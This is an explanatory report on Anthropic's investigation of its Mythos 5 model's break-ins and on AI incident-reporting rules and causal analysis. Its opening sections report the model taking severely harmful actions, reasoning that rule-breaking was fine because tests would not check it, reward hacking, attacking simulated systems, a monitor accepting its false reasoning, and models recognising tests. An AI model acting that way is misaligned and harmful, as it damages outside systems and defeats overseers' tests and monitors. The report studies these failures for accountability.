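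### The search through training

Anthropic also tried to find out why Mythos 5 reasoned this way, but found no single root cause. It built 12 scenarios to provoke biased reasoning, ran each model through them five times and had another model score the results from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, slightly better than Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Yet in the simulated exercises it took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 22 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 39 per cent for Opus 4.8. Biased reasoning, at least as this score measures it, therefore can't explain why Mythos 5 took such actions so much more often.

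Anthropic then searched the records of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks. It found mild forms of biased reasoning in about 2 to 3 per cent of episodes. Most often, the model wrote that breaking a rule did not matter because the tests would not check it. In about 0.025 per cent of episodes, it wrote that reckless or dishonest acts were justified because the website or application was simulated, which was true in training. These episodes mainly involved flawed tasks whose intended solution was unavailable.

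Neither behaviour became more common as Mythos 5's training went on, so Anthropic doubts that training rewarded either one directly. That inference is reasonable, but training could still have sustained a habit that would otherwise have faded.

Anthropic's most useful finding is that it probably contributed to Mythos 5's misconduct by dropping a few training environments, a decision it now calls a mistake. In these environments, the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of the model with them and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it as Mythos 5.

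To test this, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and gave it more of this kind of training. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, whereas the released Mythos 5 only got down to 4.1. This shows that such training can reduce the bias, but the copy trained on a broader set of environments than the ones Anthropic had dropped, so the result doesn't show what the dropped ones would have done. Anthropic could run a more direct test by restarting the rejected version of Mythos 5 at the points in the incident transcript where the released model went wrong and measuring how often it makes the same choices, but the assessment doesn't report such a test.

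Anthropic also suspects reward hacking, which means earning rewards by exploiting flaws in a task instead of completing it. For the August statement, it trained a model on 80 flawed environments, and the model became willing to attack simulated outside systems. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, this model carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while Mythos 5 and the other released models never did. Reward hacking is therefore enough to produce such behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that it caused Mythos 5's behaviour.

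OpenAI had an easier problem with GPT-4o's flattery in 2025, because the flattery arrived with a single update, which OpenAI withdrew within days. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That May, OpenAI wrote that it believed the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Restoring the previous version reversed every change at once, so it tested the update as a whole but could not show how much the ratings had mattered. Anthropic had no single update to reverse, because its incidents involved several models trained months apart.

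The two companies had made similar decisions, though. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the new GPT-4o was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. Anthropic had noticed a small decline in its alignment tests but preferred the version that people enjoyed using. In both cases the warning was weak at the time and became a convincing explanation only after the failure.

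Anthropic attributes the better behaviour of its newer models partly to more alignment training. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in only about a third of the simulated exercises. Järviniemi and colleagues found a larger drop in a set of 100 simulated scenarios, where Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of samples and Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent. But the newer models suspected that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which considered this in only 2 per cent of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the models recognising a test.

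### Outside criticism and METR's investigation

Early outside criticism focused on Anthropic's security, as the July account had encouraged. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said many people in cybersecurity would see the lapse as "sloppy", according to Gallagher, Manson and Robertson's *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*. He added that an ordinary security company could face lawsuits and regulatory action for similar mistakes. In ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*, Jake Moore of the security firm ESET called the incidents a "clear design fault" and wanted more attention to the permissions people give AI. Both comments were fair about the open connection, but neither addressed the models' behaviour.

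Later critics were more concerned that Anthropic was investigating its own product. The University of Surrey commentary *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions*, published after the August statement, called for independent scrutiny of how companies train their models. In SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security firm ImmuniWeb, warned that companies using such incidents for marketing and fundraising were "playing with fire".

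Anthropic's revised account in September put more of the blame on its models and training than its July account had, which is some evidence of good faith. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its interpretation of that run. They can't check its account of training in the same way, because Anthropic chose which records to search, which experiments to run and which results to report. Outside scrutiny can add a lot even before it produces a report. In the case of the fourth incident, Anthropic discovered the missing transcripts while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

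Anthropic has engaged METR to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR, which is useful because AISI has a failure of its own to explain. The initial term was eight weeks from September, with an option to extend. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents. A report it published on 5 November came from a separate investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

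METR's separate report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how an outside review can still depend on the company. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. Details of how Anthropic trained Mythos 5 could be just as commercially sensitive, and readers would need them to judge any finding by METR about the root cause.

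## What incident-reporting rules ask for, and what software can supply

Anthropic decided for itself when to explain its models' break-ins and how much to say about the causes. Reporting laws take part of that decision away from companies, but their requirements vary widely. Depending on the law, a company may have to describe what happened, judge whether its AI system probably caused the harm, or work out why the system behaved as it did.

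### Descriptions, likely links and root causes

California's SB 53, a 2025 law covering developers of the most powerful models, requires only a description of the incident. A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a short, plain account of events. The definition is mostly limited to deaths, injuries and catastrophes, so Anthropic's break-ins would probably fall outside it because nobody was hurt.

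NHTSA's standing general order on automated driving also requires companies to describe crashes in which the driving software was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Since an amendment in June 2025, companies have had five days to report serious crashes, and they report minor ones monthly. The form includes a written narrative and details such as the road, the weather and the vehicle's speed, but a company doesn't have to name a cause. The order doesn't cover a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Waymo gave the cause of its cars' illegal passes in a recall filing, which a company makes only after deciding that there is a defect.

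Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link" (European Commission, *Article 73*, as amended in July 2026). Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights. The report normally goes to the authority that supervises products in the country where the incident happened.

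The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines a causal link with a but-for test. A malfunction counts as a cause if a working system would have prevented the harm "in its concrete form", or would probably have done so. The phrase "in its concrete form" helps with pre-emption, where one cause acts before another that would have done similar harm. If Suzy's rock reaches a bottle first and breaks it, her throw passes the test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later and in a slightly different way. But the phrase doesn't help when the harm would have been identical without the malfunction. If one company made the robot's camera software and another made the stuck door contact, each could argue that the robot would have hit the door anyway.

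Indirect causes count too, such as a wrong analysis of a scan that leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. But the draft excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors" by users, and people could disagree about which errors are unexpected. The NTSB considered the Uber operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and on that view even a serious error can be expected.

A root-cause analysis is a much bigger demand. The requirement is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow to show that they meet a separate reporting duty in the Act. The analysis must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. Responding to an earlier draft, Ezell and colleagues complained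 that the EU had not described how to carry out such an analysis or what information to base it on. The final code still prescribes no method and requires no counterfactual test. Its list of factors is open-ended but doesn't mention training, where Anthropic eventually looked for the causes of Mythos 5's behaviour.

| Rule | First report due | Recipient | Required statement about causes |
|---|---|---|---|
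| SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | none beyond a plain description |
| NHTSA's standing order | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for minor ones | NHTSA | none beyond a narrative |
| Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | national authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | a likely causal link, followed by an investigation |
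| EU code | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | a chain of events first, then a root-cause analysis |

### What applies in December 2026

When the European Commission announced its draft guidance, it expected reporting under Article 73 to begin in August 2026 (*AI Act*, 2025). In July 2026 the EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems because, according to the amending law on EUR-Lex, standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

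The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postpones the sections that define high-risk systems and set out most of their providers' duties. It doesn't postpone the chapter that contains Article 73, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply yet. On the most natural reading, the reporting duty is in force but nobody has to report anything under it.

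Article 73 will still not cover many systems after 2027. A system whose type and model was on the market before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Cars and aircraft have their own laws, so Article 73 would not apply to a crash like the one in Tempe. The July amendments also exempted machinery, probably including the delivery robot. The Commission must write equivalent reporting requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

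The guidance is also late. The Act set a deadline of August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September, and Latvia's central bank still listed it as a draft after the July 2026 amendments.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The National Law Review confirms that the July amendments did not delay them. A developer can ignore the code if it shows in some other way that it complies with the duties. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

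### Days to report, months to explain

The NTSB took 20 months to explain the Tempe crash, and Anthropic took six weeks to correct its first account of the break-ins. No company can do that work in two days, and 15 days usually isn't enough either, so the European rules split the report into stages.

Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete report on time and a complete one later, and sets no deadline for the complete one. The code is stricter and requires an initial report covering the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence available, the company's response and any recommendations to the authorities. The root-cause analysis and any related patterns, such as near misses, can come later. The company must send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

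The weakness is that the code defines "resolved" as having taken corrective measures, not as having found the cause. Suppose the code had covered Waymo's cars and Waymo had declared the school-bus problem resolved when it finished its update on 17 November 2025. Its final report would have been due on 16 January 2026, four days after a car with the update drove past a school bus in Austin because a remote assistant had given it a wrong answer. Waymo might well have submitted an incomplete diagnosis as final, and the code has no procedure for reopening a final report.

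An early explanation does less damage if readers can see that it is provisional. The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems has a field for marking a report as initial, follow-up or final. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the template for general-purpose models, published in November 2025, has no such field.

Repairing a system quickly can also destroy evidence of why it failed. Article 73 forbids a provider to alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it tells the authorities first. The European Commission counts software updates, changed log files, overwritten training data and disabled monitoring tools as possible alterations. A company that must urgently update a dangerous system should therefore notify the authorities first and keep a working copy of the old version. Rerunning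 the system on a separate copy doesn't alter the original.

### The evidence each kind of cause needs

Ezell and colleagues' framework for AI agents links system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors to particular records, so it helps an investigator decide what to save. Cognitive errors include failing to notice an input, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry that action out. For example, a coding agent building a payment page might overlook existing code, misunderstand what a subscription is, build its own risky card form instead of using a standard one, or forget to handle errors.

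| Type of cause | Example | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | an update made the model too agreeable | change logs, system prompts, records from the surrounding software |
| Contextual factor | a web page contained hidden commands | user's request, material the agent read, details of its tools |
| Cognitive error | the agent misread the request | reasoning text, answers and actions |

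The categories are meant to generate hypotheses. One incident can involve all three, and a poorly chosen reward could count as a system factor or as part of the task's context. Evidence for cognitive errors is the hardest to trust because it relies heavily on the chain of thought, which may not accurately reflect the system's reasoning.

They also separate what a company should report from what it should keep for investigators who ask. The report should include the exact model version, settings such as the temperature, a description of each tool, and logs with private details removed. The company should keep complete logs, records of each change to the system, and the state of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the incident.

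A rerun needs more than a report does:

- **The transcript as the model received it.** This includes the system prompt, tool results and any summary that replaced earlier steps. A transcript rebuilt from what the user saw will leave some of this out.
- **Snapshots of files and databases.** An investigator who wants to restart an agent at step 30 needs the files as they were at step 30, not as the agent left them.
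- **The same model, settings and surrounding software.** The model's name isn't enough if the company updates it under the same name.
- **Stand-ins for live services.** These allow the agent to send an email or delete a volume without any real effect.

Recorded replies work well in place of a service only while the agent repeats its original requests. If an investigator edits the prompt and the agent sends a new request, the recording will not contain a reply to it. A dummy version of the service, or a language model imitating the service, then has to generate one. The investigator should test either substitute on the unedited run first.

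Companies may delete evidence before anyone knows they need it. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and kept those that broke its rules for up to two years. Some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. Anthropic was able to find its January 2026 break-in many months later because it still had the transcripts from its own tests. If a customer's agent did similar damage, the company might have no transcript.

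The code requires companies to document the information they gather and to keep that documentation for at least five years. It doesn't require them to keep the old model in working order, so investigators could have a full transcript but no model to rerun it on. The July 2026 amendments could help, because they let the AI Office order a company to retain data and documents and to provide access to the system. This power covers the systems the office supervises, which are mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

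### One report, field by field

Suppose a fire service starts using a new AI system in January 2028 to rank emergency calls, a use the AI Act treats as high-risk. A speech recogniser transcribes each call. A language model then assigns a priority from 1 (send an engine now) to 4 (not urgent), and a dispatcher can change it.

On 4 March a caller says, "There's smoke coming under next door's door." The recogniser transcribes "smoke" as "some". The model gives the call priority 4, and its logged reasoning describes a complaint about a leak. The dispatcher has 11 calls waiting and accepts the ranking. An engine leaves 19 minutes later, and a resident goes to hospital after inhaling smoke. The fire service reviews the call on 6 March and tells the provider that day, so the provider has until 21 March to report.

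The fields below come from the draft form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025).

| Field | Entry | How to complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of incident and detection | 4 March; 6 March | software, from records |
| Date the provider knew it had to report | 6 March | a person's judgement |
| Type of harm | harm to a person's health | hospital's assessment |
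| Software version | 5.2, installed 19 February | software, from records |
| What went wrong | a call about smoke got priority 4 | software, from records; a person listens to the call |
| Effects | engine left 19 minutes late; one person in hospital | fire service and hospital records |
| Likely causality | recogniser wrote "some" for "smoke" | software proposes; reruns test |
| Number of users affected | 14 other doubtful calls | software searches; a person checks |
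| Action taken | dispatchers now read every priority 4 call | software, from records |
| Further investigations | rerun with the correct word; rerun with older instructions | software proposes; an investigator chooses |
| Root causes (final report only) | see below | reruns, then judgement about where to stop |
| Is the risk assessment still adequate? | no | independent judgement |
| Declaration that the report is correct | signature | a named person |

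Software can complete much of this within minutes if the records exist. The first cause it proposes is reasonable, because the recording and the transcript differ by one important word and the model's reasoning follows from that error.

But version 5.2 also changed the model's instructions. To reduce false alarms, the provider had told the model to give complaints about neighbours a low priority unless the caller mentioned danger. The model's reasoning never refers to this rule. An investigator reruns the ranking 100 times under each combination, with these invented results:

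| Word in the transcript | Instructions | Runs giving priority 4 |
|---|---|---|
| "some" | new | 91 |
| "smoke" | new | 3 |
| "some" | old | 8 |
| "smoke" | old | 1 |

Fixing either the misheard word or the new rule would almost always have prevented the low ranking, so both are contributing factors, like the robot's camera label and planner rule. A draft based only on the log would have identified the recogniser's error as the cause. The provider might then have improved the recogniser but kept the rule, which would keep lowering the priority of other garbled calls.

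The reruns explain the ranking, but a fire investigator and a doctor would have to judge whether sending an engine 19 minutes earlier would have kept the resident out of hospital. Article 73 requires only a reasonable likelihood of a causal link, so the provider can report before the investigator and doctor have finished.

Someone also has to decide whether the dispatcher made an unexpected error by accepting the ranking. The provider would benefit from saying yes, because it could then argue that the incident wasn't reportable, and the form has a box for that outcome. A dispatcher with 11 calls waiting will predictably rely on the ranking, but the provider shouldn't be the only one to decide whether the error was unexpected.

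The provider also chooses what to name as the root cause. It could name the new rule, its failure to test the rule on badly transcribed calls, or the lack of any requirement to do so. Software can list these candidates and search for test records, but it can't determine from the records alone which one the provider ought to repair. Even in the final report, the form has space only for "possible root causes".

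### The case for automated drafting

The strongest argument for automation is speed. A company with two days to report could use software to assemble the timeline, versions and settings while its engineers contain the damage. Software can also save the evidence before routine deletion removes it.

Software also helps with volume. A person can read the log of one bad call but not the logs of every call since February. Counting the users affected and finding the related patterns that must be reported under the code both require searches of that size. Anthropic, for example, could not have scanned all its transcripts by hand.

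Automated drafts can also use the same fields and units in every report, which makes incidents easier to compare. But if the categories are too broad, different failures can be grouped together. Ezell and colleagues cite an example of two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle, one connected with unexpected braking and the other with a misidentified stop sign. Both could be recorded under the same harm and technical cause, although they need different repairs.

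### The case against it

A well-written draft can hide a weak explanation. In the fire example, the software's account would read just as well if it left out the instruction change. Even the best methods for finding the decisive step in an agent's log often pick the wrong one. A drafting model can also accept false reasoning in the log, as Anthropic's monitor did with Mythos 5. Busy staff may then approve the draft for the same reason the dispatcher approved the ranking.

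A company reporting on itself has reasons to prefer some causes to others. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have the best access to the evidence but poor incentives to share some of their findings, and may not use the best methods of causal analysis. The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal, which doubts that this will hold in practice. If it doesn't, a careful lawyer will prefer a vague causal statement to a precise one. Software can make this worse by letting a company generate several plausible explanations and submit the least damaging.

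An authority can reduce the problem by requiring the draft to mark which statements come from records, which are untested proposals and which held up in a rerun. The authority also needs the underlying logs, because the draft quotes only what the company's software selected from them.

Insurers could provide another check. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. They also want a shared database of incidents and mandatory disclosure of severe ones. An insurer has good reason to question a customer's account because it may have to pay the claim, but it also has a stake in the findings. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies might exclude losses caused by failures at the underlying model's supplier. That would give the insurer a financial reason to attribute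 a loss to the model, and the customer a financial reason to attribute it to its own instructions.
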